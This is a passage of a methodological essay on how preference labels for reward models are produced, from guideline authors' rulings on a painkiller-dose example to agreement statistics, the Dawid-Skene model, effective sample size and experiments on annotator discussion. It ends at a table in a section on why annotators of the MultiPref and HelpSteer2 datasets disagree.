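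Coyne would split the headache question into three. Coyne classes the accuracy of a medication dose as a factual matter, so annotators should supply evidence, and a pharmacist's label is worth more than most. Whether users want the dose is a question about a population, so the developer should ask a representative sample and keep the percentages. Whether this company's assistant ought to give doses is partly the company's decision, because the company will answer for the harm. Coyne counts such responsibility in favour of extension. Someone who thinks the matter is too important to leave to a company will want a body with authority to decide it.

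The author's ruling is a legitimate answer to the question about company policy, but it should not affect the answers about accuracy or what users want. However, the annotator gives only one label for all three questions.

An annotator's role may also change partway through a case. When she explains why the case is hard, she is giving the author evidence that might change the author's mind. Once the author has answered, she is extending the author's judgment. Coyne assigns roles to projects, or to qualities like accuracy and tone within them, but when annotators consult, the role can differ from one label to the next.

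### Judges who confer

Measurement theory mostly assumes that judges work independently, and the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff requires this of coders. In her 1994 article "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?", the education researcher Pamela Moss asked whether independence always supports validity. *Theory Under Construction* describes her argument.

Moss was thinking about complicated work, such as the portfolios that teachers submit for assessment. Conventionally, readers score each item separately, without seeing the other items or knowing much about the teacher. Moss suggested that expert readers should instead read the whole portfolio, form their own interpretations and then debate them, aiming for consensus. She noted that universities already make hiring and tenure decisions this way.

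Moss wanted to make room for another approach without abolishing reliability. She argued that validity can do without reliability if reliability means "consistency among independent measures" (quoted in the blog post *when assessment fails*). Matters, Pitman and O'Brien, writing from Queensland's school studies board in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing* (1998), also wanted judgment in context to play a larger part alongside standardized methods.

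In *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (1994), a reply to Moss, the psychometrician Robert Mislevy agreed that validity can exist without reliability if reliability just means certain coefficients, such as the correlation between raters. But he argued that validity does require reliability in the sense of evidence credible enough for the conclusion, because people who accept weak or misleading observations can reach a correct conclusion only by luck.

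Mislevy's point means that anyone who defends negotiated labels needs evidence other than agreement between separate judges, because the panel members conferred. The panel could record what each member thought before the discussion and which reasons changed their minds, or a second panel could hear the same case. A consensus with no record behind it might reflect the best argument or the most senior member's opinion.

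However, people who score separately may have negotiated the standard together beforehand. O'Neill (2011), in *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment*, describes essay-marking sessions in which readers discuss sample papers until they have absorbed the scoring guide, and then mark alone. Annotators who go through calibration do much the same. Psychometricians are warier of discussion after scoring. O'Neill quotes one of them, Edward Haertel, warning that adjudication violates the assumptions of many statistical models.

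To put interpretive assessment into practice, Ginette Delandshere and Anthony Petrosky designed a procedure for certifying American teachers in which judges wrote interpretive summaries of each teacher's work. The certifying body needed numbers, so they built a way to convert the summaries into scores, and found the process "contrived, somewhat arbitrary, and overly reductionist". The preference labels used to train reward models discard even more, since they reduce a discussion between an annotator and a guideline author to A or B.

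Moss's argument would support some kinds of negotiated label. Suppose three annotators who know something about medicines read both headache responses, disagree, and debate them with the author on equal terms. Their verdict on which response is better advice probably deserves more trust than three quick clicks. Her argument gives much less support to the ruling in the example, because there one person asked and another answered. It also works best where knowing more makes someone a better judge. If the question is what the public wants, a well-informed debate can make annotators worse judges, because the public hasn't had that debate.

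### Labels as measurements of policy

A developer could reply that the labels are meant to measure how well a response conforms to the developer's policy, not anyone's taste, and that they may do this accurately. A driving examiner likewise grades a driver against the test's standards and isn't faulted for leaving out what pedestrians thought.

This is a good reply for settled rules. Under DeepMind's rule against offering financial advice, for example, whether a response recommends a particular share is a fact about the response before any annotator reads it, and that fact causes the annotator to mark a violation. This satisfies Borsboom and colleagues' definition. A developer can also gather the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl wanted, for instance by giving the rule to new annotators and seeing whether they mark the same responses. Consulting the author then improves the measurement,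 as checking a scale against a known weight does.

A developer who gives this reply has to stop describing the result as what people prefer. Coyne uses the term misattribution for public descriptions that don't match how a project works. If a company says it deferred to its annotators when it was telling them what to choose, some of the responsibility for a harmful answer appears to pass to the annotators, although the company kept control.

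The reply is harder to defend when the ruling creates the policy during labelling. If another page of the guidelines had a rule that information from a package leaflet never counts as harmful, the ruling would only restate existing policy. The dose would have been the right choice all along, and earlier labels for the pharmacist would have been mistakes. But in the example the guidelines didn't settle the matter, and perhaps the author had no view on it either. If so, earlier labels for the pharmacist weren't mistakes about the policy, because there was no policy on the point.

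The annotator's own label does measure conformity to the ruling, because the ruling had already been made and caused her choice. The measurement is accurate, but it reveals only the choice that the ruling produced.

Her colleagues' later labels are more informative because they have to judge whether each new response gives the leaflet's dose with a proper warning, and not all of them do. The objection holds for these labels, but it weakens again in cases the ruling may not cover, such as when the user mentions having had three glasses of wine. The leaflet still states a dose, but the author probably wasn't thinking of drinkers. An annotator who decides such a case without asking is making a little more policy, and nobody else will know about it.

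Any measure of conformity therefore has to specify the date of the policy it refers to. Suppose the team labels 1,000 pairs like the headache one, 400 before the ruling and 600 after it, and the share of labels favouring the dose rises from 40% to 95%. In total, 160 + 570 = 730 labels, or 73%, favour the dose, and a reward model fitted to all 1,000 labels will score the dose about 1 higher than the pharmacist. Fitted to each period separately, it would favour the pharmacist by 0.41 before the ruling and the dose by 2.94 after it. The pooled gap doesn't measure conformity to any policy the company ever had.

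It also helps if the policy is steady enough to measure. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of summary comparisons, so on many pairs the researchers' judgment depended on which researcher was asked. A developer could test whether the author's judgment is steady by showing the author the painkiller question again after some months, without the earlier answer. If the author now prefers the pharmacist response, annotators had no settled judgment to extend and could only remember the earlier ruling.

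The author's reason for the ruling also matters. Suppose the author chose the dose because they believed most users want it. This is Coyne's exception, in which the designers want to match the community's view. If 60% of users would rather be sent to a pharmacist, the ruling is wrong, and annotators who follow it perfectly will repeat the mistake in every label. If the author instead chose the dose because the company is willing to answer for repeating what a leaflet says, a survey of users wouldn't show that the ruling was mistaken. The labels would be the same in both cases, so a developer has to find out why the author ruled as they did to know whether the labels are any good.

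## What shared rulings do to agreement statistics

High agreement between annotators is much weaker evidence of good labels once they follow the same rulings. Shared rulings can also make a large dataset much less informative than its size suggests.

### Why coders have to work separately

The usual rules for agreement studies come from content analysis, where coders sort material such as newspaper articles into categories. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, treat agreement as evidence that a different set of coders with the same instructions would produce the same data. This inference works only if the coders haven't conferred. Agreement beyond chance then probably comes from the instructions or the articles, which another set of coders would also have. If the coders have talked, their agreement may instead come from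 a conversation that the other set wouldn't have had.

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to a program for coding texts, Krippendorff requires coders to work from identical written instructions "and only these", and not to communicate about the task. Letting them discuss how to read the instructions, or settle doubts by consensus, produces "deceptively higher" agreement.

In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) list common practices in language research that break Krippendorff's rules, including letting annotators consult each other about problems the instructions didn't foresee and adding new rules to the instructions during labelling. A shared ruling therefore breaks Krippendorff's rules whether or not anyone writes it down. These standards are strict, and Artstein and Poesio think some of Krippendorff's recommendations may not suit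 their field.

The rules allow annotators to discuss items, but the agreement that follows doesn't count as evidence of reliability. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes the standard procedure: write guidelines, test whether annotators who work separately agree, revise the guidelines, and test again. The team can discuss freely between tests. If newcomers who had only the written guidelines agreed on questions like the painkiller one, the ruling would be clear enough to reproduce. Stiennon and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers reached about 95% agreement on the summaries they had discussed, but that figure isn't evidence of reliability in Krippendorff's sense.

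### Three annotators and one ruling

Suppose every pair of responses has one right answer and each of three annotators finds it 75% of the time. They work separately and their mistakes are unrelated. Any two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of response pairs. The majority is right when all three are right (42.2% of response pairs) or exactly two are (another 42.2%), so it is right 84.4% of the time.

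Now suppose all three annotators follow one ruling, which gives the right answer on 75% of the pairs it covers. They always agree, but a majority vote no longer helps because it counts the same answer three times.

| How the annotators reach their labels | Agreement between any two | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, each right 75% of the time | 62.5% | 84.4% |
| One ruling, right 75% of the time | 100% | 75% |
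| One ruling improved by discussion, right 90% of the time | 100% | 90% |

Discussion can improve labels, since a ruling that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than three separate votes. But agreement is 100% whether the shared ruling is good, mediocre, or wrong on most pairs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 1 in all three cases as long as the annotators use both options.

In real projects, shared rulings cover only some of the pairs, and annotators judge the rest separately. InstructGPT's annotators agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If they judged every pair separately and were equally accurate, each was right about 84% of the time, since 0.836² + 0.164² is 72.6%. But if each was right only 75% of the time, they would agree on 62.5% of the pairs they judged separately, and shared rulings on 27% of all pairs would raise the total to the same figure, since 0.27 × 100%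 + 0.73 × 62.5% is also 72.6%. Both calculations are hypothetical, and many other mixtures would produce the same agreement rate.

### Combining labels with the Dawid-Skene model

When several people label the same item, it makes sense to give more weight to the more accurate annotators. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) uses patient records to show how to estimate each annotator's error rate even when nobody knows the right answers. The procedure starts from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and scores each annotator against it. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to annotators who made fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

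The key assumption, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out, is conditional independence. For three annotators with answers y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a true label t, it says

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | t) = P(y₁ | t) × P(y₂ | t) × P(y₃ | t).

In words, once the right answer is known, one annotator's answer gives no further information about another's. Annotators may agree often, but only because each tends to find the right answer independently.

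If A and B are initially equally likely to be right, a vote for A from someone who is right 75% of the time makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of A. Three such votes, if independent, make the odds 27 to 1, which is a 96.4% chance that A is right. If all three annotators were following one ruling, their votes reflect only one judgment, and the odds are still 3 to 1.

Counting a shared ruling as independent votes can change which response wins. Suppose two annotators choose A because they follow the same ruling, which is right 75% of the time. A third, who is right 80% of the time and doesn't know about the ruling, chooses B. The model multiplies the odds of 3 to 1 from each vote for A to get 9 to 1, compares that with 4 to 1 for B, and picks A. Counting the ruling once gives A only 3 to 1, so B is more likely to be right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*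 (2026) works through a similar case with three AI judges, two of them closely related. Even with each judge's true accuracy supplied, the calculation that assumes independence picks the opposite answer from the one that accounts for the relationship.

In practice, the model infers each annotator's accuracy from agreement, so annotators who follow the same ruling appear more accurate than they are, and a colleague who missed the ruling appears error-prone. If three annotators always agree, the best fit gives all three an error rate of zero.

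AI judges are a real example of shared errors, although they don't consult anyone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models decide how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels for each pair. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. A plain majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, and the Dawid-Skene model 70.7%. Judges with the same individual error patterns but unrelated mistakes would have reached about 94%.

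### How much 10,000 labels are worth

Many preference pairs have only one label, so there is no agreement to measure and nothing to combine. But the same ruling still affects labels on different pairs, so if the painkiller ruling is wrong, the labels on dozens of similar questions are probably wrong too.

A standard formula from survey statistics, which Kohli credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook, measures the loss of precision. Surveys have the same problem when fifty respondents live on one street, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. Let n be the total number of labels and m the number that each ruling governs, assumed equal for all rulings. Each label scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and σ² is the variance of that score. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the scores of two labels under the same ruling. This correlation is 0 if an error in one label gives no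 information about the other, and 1 if the two labels are always right or wrong together. For now, assume that errors under different rulings are unrelated.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances between items. Each label contributes σ² of its own, plus ρσ² for each of the m − 1 other labels under its ruling. The sum of all n scores therefore has variance nσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average score, which is the error rate:

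σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n.

With N unrelated labels the variance would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would give an equally precise average:

N = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose 200 rulings govern 10,000 labels, so m is 50, and ρ is 0.2. The denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 926 independent ones. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the margin of error on that rate is ±2.8 percentage points, not the ±0.8 calculated by treating the labels as independent.

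A correlation of 0.2 can arise without terrible rulings, for example if 150 of the rulings left about 14% of their labels wrong and the other 50 left about 59% wrong.

Collecting more labels under the same 200 rulings adds little to the effective sample size. Doubling the dataset to 20,000 labels raises it from 926 to 962, and no number of labels can raise it above 200/0.2 = 1,000. Spreading the original 10,000 labels over 400 rulings, with ρ unchanged, would raise it to 1,724, because the labels would reflect twice as many separate decisions.

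*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the formula to panels of AI judges. Here n is the number of judges who vote on one item, and m equals n because the whole panel forms a single group. Ten judges whose errors correlated at 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons tested, one system looked significantly better than another if every vote counted as independent, but not if the test allowed for the correlation.

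They caution that the effective size doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Similarly, the figure of 926 describes how precisely 10,000 labels estimate an average. A reward model trained on those labels still has 10,000 pairs of responses to learn from, and may learn a good deal about things the rulings didn't cover, such as clear writing.

### Why an error in a ruling does not average out

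Unrelated mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, mostly shrink the gap between two responses' scores without changing which is ahead, but a wrong ruling pushes every label it covers in the same direction. If it covers 50 labels and annotators follow it 95% of the time, about 48 will be wrong. With 500 labels, about 475 would be wrong, giving the reward model more evidence for the same mistake.

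In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) used simulated data with known true labels to show that random and systematic errors have different effects. They added errors to the labels, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the resulting examples, and tested it on another 1,000. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, and it scored higher against the true labels than against the flawed ones. When the simulated coder instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. When the overuse was strong, testing against that coder's labels overstated the network's performance, and with some of the data this happened even at a kappa above 0.8. A wrong ruling is more like the overused label than like random error.

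Wrong rulings can partly cancel out across a dataset if some favour caution too much and others too little. This reduces the error in the overall average, but a user who asks about painkillers still gets an answer shaped by the ruling on painkillers.

Errors in the rulings may not cancel even in the average, because the same guideline author may have written all 200 rulings. If that author is generally too cautious, errors under different rulings are related, although the formula assumes they aren't. Each label has 9,950 others under different rulings, so a correlation of only 0.02 with each of them adds 199 to the denominator and reduces the effective size from 926 to about 48. More rulings from the same author would do little to fix this, but adding a second author might help.

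### Estimating ρ when rulings are logged, and when they are not

To estimate ρ, a developer needs a log of which ruling governed each label, and trusted answers for a sample of the pairs. The developer can then count how often two labels under the same ruling are both wrong. If 25% of all labels are wrong and errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 6.25% of the time. The correlation is

ρ = (share of pairs of labels that are both wrong − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

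where p is the overall share of wrong labels. If both are wrong 10% of the time, ρ is (0.10 − 0.0625) / 0.1875 = 0.2. Two labels from each ruling would give only a rough estimate, so the sample would need to be larger than that.

The effective number of independent labels also depends on what the labels are supposed to measure. If the standard is the author's rulings, the only errors are annotators' slips, which are probably close to unrelated. The correlation between errors, ρ, is then near 0, and 10,000 labels carry nearly as much information as 10,000 independent ones. If the standard is what the public prefers, ρ may be large, because a ruling can be wrong for every pair it covers.

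Without a log, the developer doesn't know which labels came from the same ruling. Grouping them by topic is a poor substitute, because a ruling about package leaflets might cover hay fever tablets as well as painkillers. Some questions are also hard for everyone, so related errors within a topic don't show that a ruling caused them. Kohli estimates that ten people who labelled the sentence pairs were worth only about four to six independent votes, although this is rough because it treats all the annotators as interchangeable.

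Other fields have methods for detecting copying without a log. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) mentions one that looks for false values shared between websites. If two sites give the same wrong birth date for someone, one of them probably copied it, because there are many possible wrong dates. A preference label has only two options, so any two annotators who are wrong about a pair make the same mistake, and a shared mistake is much weaker evidence of copying.

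Correlations between the labels themselves can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered up to 20% of their trusted answers to simulate a group of judges failing together. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent even though its majority decisions had become less reliable.

If errors under different rulings are unrelated, the effective size of a dataset ranges from the number of rulings, when ρ is 1, to the number of labels, when ρ is 0. For the 10,000 labels in the example, the range is 200 to 10,000. A developer who never logged the rulings doesn't know the lower limit.

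## What experiments on instructions and discussion found

Unlike a finished dataset, an experiment can show what annotators would have chosen under different guidelines or without talking to each other, because it gives separate groups the same items under different conditions. Researchers have run such experiments with hateful posts, biographical facts, sarcastic reviews and word games. None of these tasks is much like comparing two chatbot responses, so the results are better evidence of how guidance works than of how many preference labels it changes.

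### Personal opinions and written criteria

Facebook compared pairs of moderators who relied only on their own judgment and found that they often disagreed. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ran a more careful version in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 British crowdworkers to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. An earlier team of three annotators had split two to one on each post, so these posts were harder than typical ones.

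The first group did descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own views and researchers keep any differences. They answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group did prescriptive labelling. They had to use detailed guidelines, not their own feelings, to decide whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but got only a short definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one.

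| Instructions | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. It is low in the first and third groups because annotators would already agree about two thirds of the time by chance. An agreement rate of 73.9% is roughly what a group would reach if it split 17 to 3 on every post. With the detailed guidelines, the typical split was between 19 to 1 and unanimous.

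The third group is the most informative for preference labels. These annotators knew they were supposed to apply a standard, but they agreed with each other no more than people giving their opinions did, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues infer that they fell back on their own views. A developer who asks for the "more helpful" response and defines helpfulness in a sentence may therefore be collecting annotators' opinions while believing the labels record a policy.

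No group read the detailed guidelines and then gave a personal opinion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the guidelines changed what people thought or only what they reported. Röttger and colleagues also measured agreement but didn't count how many posts got a different majority verdict. Two sets of guidelines could both produce 94% agreement while leading to opposite verdicts on the borderline posts.

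### Arguing about questions with a right answer

The annotators in that experiment never spoke to each other. Other researchers have let crowdworkers exchange arguments, mostly on tasks with an answer to check against. One common task is deciding whether a sentence implies that a person lived in a place. Under the official rules, an annotator may conclude that a president lives in the country she governs, but not that a city official lives in the city.

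In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) had some workers write a justification for their answer. Later workers who gave the opposite answer read that justification and could change their minds, but the two sides never talked. Individual accuracy rose from 58% to 78% when the arguments came from workers selected for their reasoning. The full system reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a weighted vote derived from the Dawid-Skene model, all on the same budget. The majority vote was no more accurate than the average individual, so many workers were probably making the same mistakes on these questions.

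In an early prototype by Drapeau and colleagues, almost as many workers gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer because of a good one. In response, the researchers kept only workers whose justifications scored at least the median on a readability formula, which estimates the school grade needed to follow a text. Oddly, selecting for complicated prose worked, but it may not work elsewhere.

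In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) found in pilots that the same filter had little effect. They relied on better training instead, and replaced the one-off justification with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. On 23 hard questions about where people had lived, chatting raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for reading a single counterargument, as in MicroTalk. The chat condition had 38 workers and the other had 12.

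The researchers also tested a word game in which workers had to find the candidate related to one of the clues but to none of the forbidden words. For example, the candidates might be "business", "card" and "knot", the clues "suit" and "tie", and the forbidden words "corporation" and "speed". The answer is "card", because "business" is too close to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed. The real questions had up to ten candidates. Accuracy on them rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, or 83 of the 84 answers that 12 workers gave to seven questions.

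Those 84 answers weren't independent judgments, because workers met several partners and passed on what they had learned. One wrote, "I had window at first too, but someone else had bridge", and then repeated the other person's reasoning. Both good and bad arguments could spread through the group this way. In this experiment, expert testers had confirmed the right answers beforehand, so Chen and colleagues could tell which kind had spread.

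A chat took 225 seconds of worker time on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading a counterargument, partly because workers had to wait for replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that for ordinary training data it may be cheaper to skip discussion and collect more noisy labels. This advice is reasonable unless most annotators misread the same rule, because then someone has to point out the mistake.

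### Which disagreements people can settle

A preference label often has no answer key, and annotators may have good reasons to keep disagreeing. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) allowed for this in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for the task about where people had lived or died and a more subjective task, deciding whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic.

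Workers first labelled items alone. The researchers then put them into groups of three with one dissenter, and the groups discussed each disputed item in two rounds of text chat. Afterwards, everyone privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label. Some people dropped out, which left 308 discussions to analyse, including 102 between two people.

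Members also said what they thought had caused the disagreement. When everyone in a group blamed personal taste, the odds of resolving the case were almost 90% lower than when no one did. The odds were about 75% lower when members blamed a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. These figures come from a statistical model that controls for the other factors, but they don't establish causation. Members gave their explanations after the discussion, and people who have just failed to persuade each other may be quicker to call something a matter of taste.

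Once the model controlled for these reasons, sarcasm cases were no harder to resolve than biographical ones. Two people who disagreed were more likely to settle a case than three people split two to one. Groups whose members all wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. Perhaps in the easy cases one person had spotted something and did most of the explaining.

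In the headache example, suppose one annotator chose the pharmacist response because she had missed the warning in the response that gives the dose. A colleague could point it out, and they would probably agree quickly. If they disagree about whether an assistant should give doses at all, discussion is less likely to help, and they will have to ask the guideline author. Authors may therefore be asked disproportionately about pairs where annotators have no shared reason to prefer either response. If so, a ruling on these pairs adds more of the author's own judgment than a ruling on a typical pair would.

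Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to identify such cases before anyone discussed them. Their annotators rated each item by marking the whole range they would accept on a scale. Wide ranges mean that individual annotators find the item ambiguous, whereas narrow ranges in different places mean that the annotators are each fairly sure but disagree. Chen and Zhang expected additional context to help with ambiguity and discussion to help with disagreement.

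The researchers used 50 pairs of words, rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, rated for toxicity. Small groups discussed the items and had to propose a general guideline for each one they disagreed about. Removing duplicates left six guidelines for word pairs and five for comments. One guideline was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Under another, opposites such as light and dark counted as similar. The researchers then gave the guidelines to 25 annotators per task who had not taken part in the discussions.

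These guidelines are in effect rulings, so giving them to newcomers tests whether a ruling works without the conversation that produced it. Among the 10% of items with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced Chen and Zhang's measure of disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Across all items, they had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. Some guidelines were narrow and others were vague. For example, one was about "condescending" statements, and people can disagree about what is condescending.

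Each task had only five such items, a tenth of 50. Items chosen for unusually high disagreement also tend to show less of it when measured again, whatever happens in between. Chen and Zhang partly checked for this with a separate group that saw extra context instead of the guidelines. That group's disagreement on the same items didn't fall significantly. Context did reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments.

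On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines reduced disagreement but made individual annotators less certain. Chen and Zhang suggest that annotators who read the guidelines noticed meanings they would otherwise have missed. A preference label would not show this uncertainty, because an unsure annotator still has to click A or B.

Schaekermann and colleagues describe an alternative from Revolt, a 2017 system for collaborative labelling. Its designers found that workers disagreed because category definitions were incomplete or ambiguous. They proposed analysing how workers had organised the items, instead of perfecting the guidelines in advance. A developer could then see which distinctions annotators had made before deciding which to adopt.

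### Better reasons or social pressure

Two annotators who agree after talking may have found the better reason, or one may have given in to avoid an argument. If the question has a right answer, accuracy helps distinguish the two. Suppose that in every pair one person is right, the other is wrong, and either is equally likely to give in. Agreement rises from 0% to 100%, but average accuracy across pairs stays at 50%. Giving in at random can't explain the large accuracy gains in Cicero, where people argued in pairs. Deferring to whoever sounded more confident might explain part of the gains, if confident people were right more often.

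Accuracy is a weaker test in groups of three. If each person is right 75% of the time and dissenters always yield to the majority, average accuracy rises to 84.4% without anyone giving a reason. The experiment therefore needs a comparison group whose members see each other's votes but don't talk.

Schaekermann and colleagues included such a group, with 26 people, and another group of 24 who reconsidered their answers alone. On the 25 biographical items with known answers, only the people who discussed them became more accurate. Seeing the votes made no detectable difference. This is good evidence that exchanging reasons improved accuracy, although the comparison groups were small and could have missed a modest effect. The result also concerns accuracy rather than conformity, since accuracy wouldn't have changed if votes had pushed as many people towards wrong answers as towards right ones.

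The researchers also report that groups with a lone dissenter ended with the original majority's answer about half the time, and conclude that their method discouraged groupthink. That conclusion seems too generous. The other half includes groups that stayed divided as well as those the dissenter won over, and there is no particular reason to expect an even split when people feel no pressure. The researchers also offered a 50-cent bonus when the whole group gave the correct answer, so a dissenter who held out could cost everyone money.

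Transcripts give some idea of why people changed their minds. In Cicero, the researchers judged that an argument had convinced the worker in 79% of changes on the biographical questions, and that the worker had learned something about the rules in another 18%. But someone who is tired of arguing can write "good point" without being convinced. Being convinced can also make labels worse, since the workers in MicroTalk's prototype who abandoned right answers had presumably found the bad arguments convincing.

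When preference labels have no answer key, an experiment would have to vary what annotators see and count how many change their choice. With the headache pair, annotators could first choose alone, then choose again privately after one of these treatments.

| What the annotator sees before choosing again | What switching would mainly reflect |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | Second thoughts |
| A colleague's opposite choice | Deference to a colleague |
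| The colleague's choice and reason | Deference, plus the effect of the reason |
| The guideline author's choice, without a reason | Deference to authority |
| The author's choice and reason | Authority, plus the effect of the reason |

Subtracting the second row from the third gives the effect of a colleague's reason, and subtracting the fourth from the fifth gives the effect of the author's. In each group, half of the annotators should start from each response, with reasons available for both. Otherwise, a good argument for the dose could look like a general effect of giving reasons. Later, everyone could privately judge a related pair that the reason covers but the author hasn't mentioned. Annotators who understood the reason should apply it there, but those who only deferred would have nothing to apply.

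Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, propose asking annotators to explain their labels and illustrate the idea with preference data for RLHF, but they did not test it in an experiment. Explanations written before any discussion would supply the reasons to use in a test like this one and would show whether the annotators had already thought of them.

### Direct and indirect contact with the task's authors

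These experiments were all short, and most involved strangers of equal rank. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) followed two groups of professional annotators for about a year. Seven worked for IBM, like the researchers, and could reach them through Slack, email and video calls. Forty worked for an outside annotation company and sent their questions through a representative. The researchers met weekly with the representative, who received their answers in batches and decided how to pass them on.

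The annotators wrote conversations to test assistants that answer from retrieved documents; they didn't compare responses. An annotator asked a question, checked and searched for relevant passages, corrected the assistant's answer and continued. The researchers wanted difficult conversations that drew on many different passages, but in a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. The researchers then explained what they wanted to the internal group in online meetings and to the external group through revised materials.

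| Average per conversation | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, main task | Internal, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers edited | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The groups started out close together and separated after the feedback, which is stronger evidence of an effect than a single comparison at the end would be. But much of the gap comes from length. The internal annotators found about 2.3 different passages per question and the external ones 1.7, a much smaller difference than the one between 17.1 and 7.3.

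Reviewers later accepted 87% of the internal conversations and 69% of the external ones, even though the outside company had already rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers were the internal annotators, who might well prefer conversations written their way. They also found that automatic checks had flagged a problem in 74% of the external conversations that reviewers rejected and 60% of those they accepted.

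Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that closer contact improved quality but somewhat reduced quantity and diversity. The external group wrote about 5,000 conversations over the year and the internal group about 1,500, mostly because the external group was larger. The internal annotators wrote more per person. The researchers base their conclusion about diversity on the internal group having fewer people to think of questions, but that group used more different passages, which is the measure of diversity they tabulate.

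The groups differed in pay and experience as well as in contact with the researchers. IBM paid its annotators by the hour, while the external ones earned a fee for each accepted conversation, so longer and harder conversations cut into their earnings. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years of annotation experience, while most of the external annotators who answered a survey had under three. The difference in pay could explain why one group responded more to a request for harder work, though it can't by itself explain why the groups were so similar in the pilot. To separate the effect of contact from that of pay, a company could put a random half of its external annotators in direct contact with the researchers and leave everything else the same.

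The researchers also learned from their direct contact with the internal annotators, who had often already raised the problems that appeared in the external group's conversations. The researchers used those comments to improve the external group's guidelines. They never received any feedback on the training materials from the external annotators. This fits the fieldwork in annotation companies, where questions passed through several people and often never reached the client.

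Quality in this study meant giving the researchers the kind of conversation they had asked for, so it isn't surprising that talking to them helped. Closer contact would probably also bring preference labels nearer to what the guideline author wants, but annotators who never reached the author might be a better source on what users prefer.

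## What released datasets and their reward models show

Unlike the experiments on instructions and discussion, released preference datasets contain thousands of real comparisons between chatbot responses, but researchers have to work out afterwards why annotators made each choice.

### Why annotators split over the same pair

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged every pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated the response with the higher score as the preferred one. The public versions had contained only combined labels, and HelpSteer2's had also left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues released the individual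 labels with the help of the datasets' creators.

They counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, and these were the main ones:

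| What the responses differed in | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | A list or headings in a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Reading of an unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Style of creative writing | Two recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
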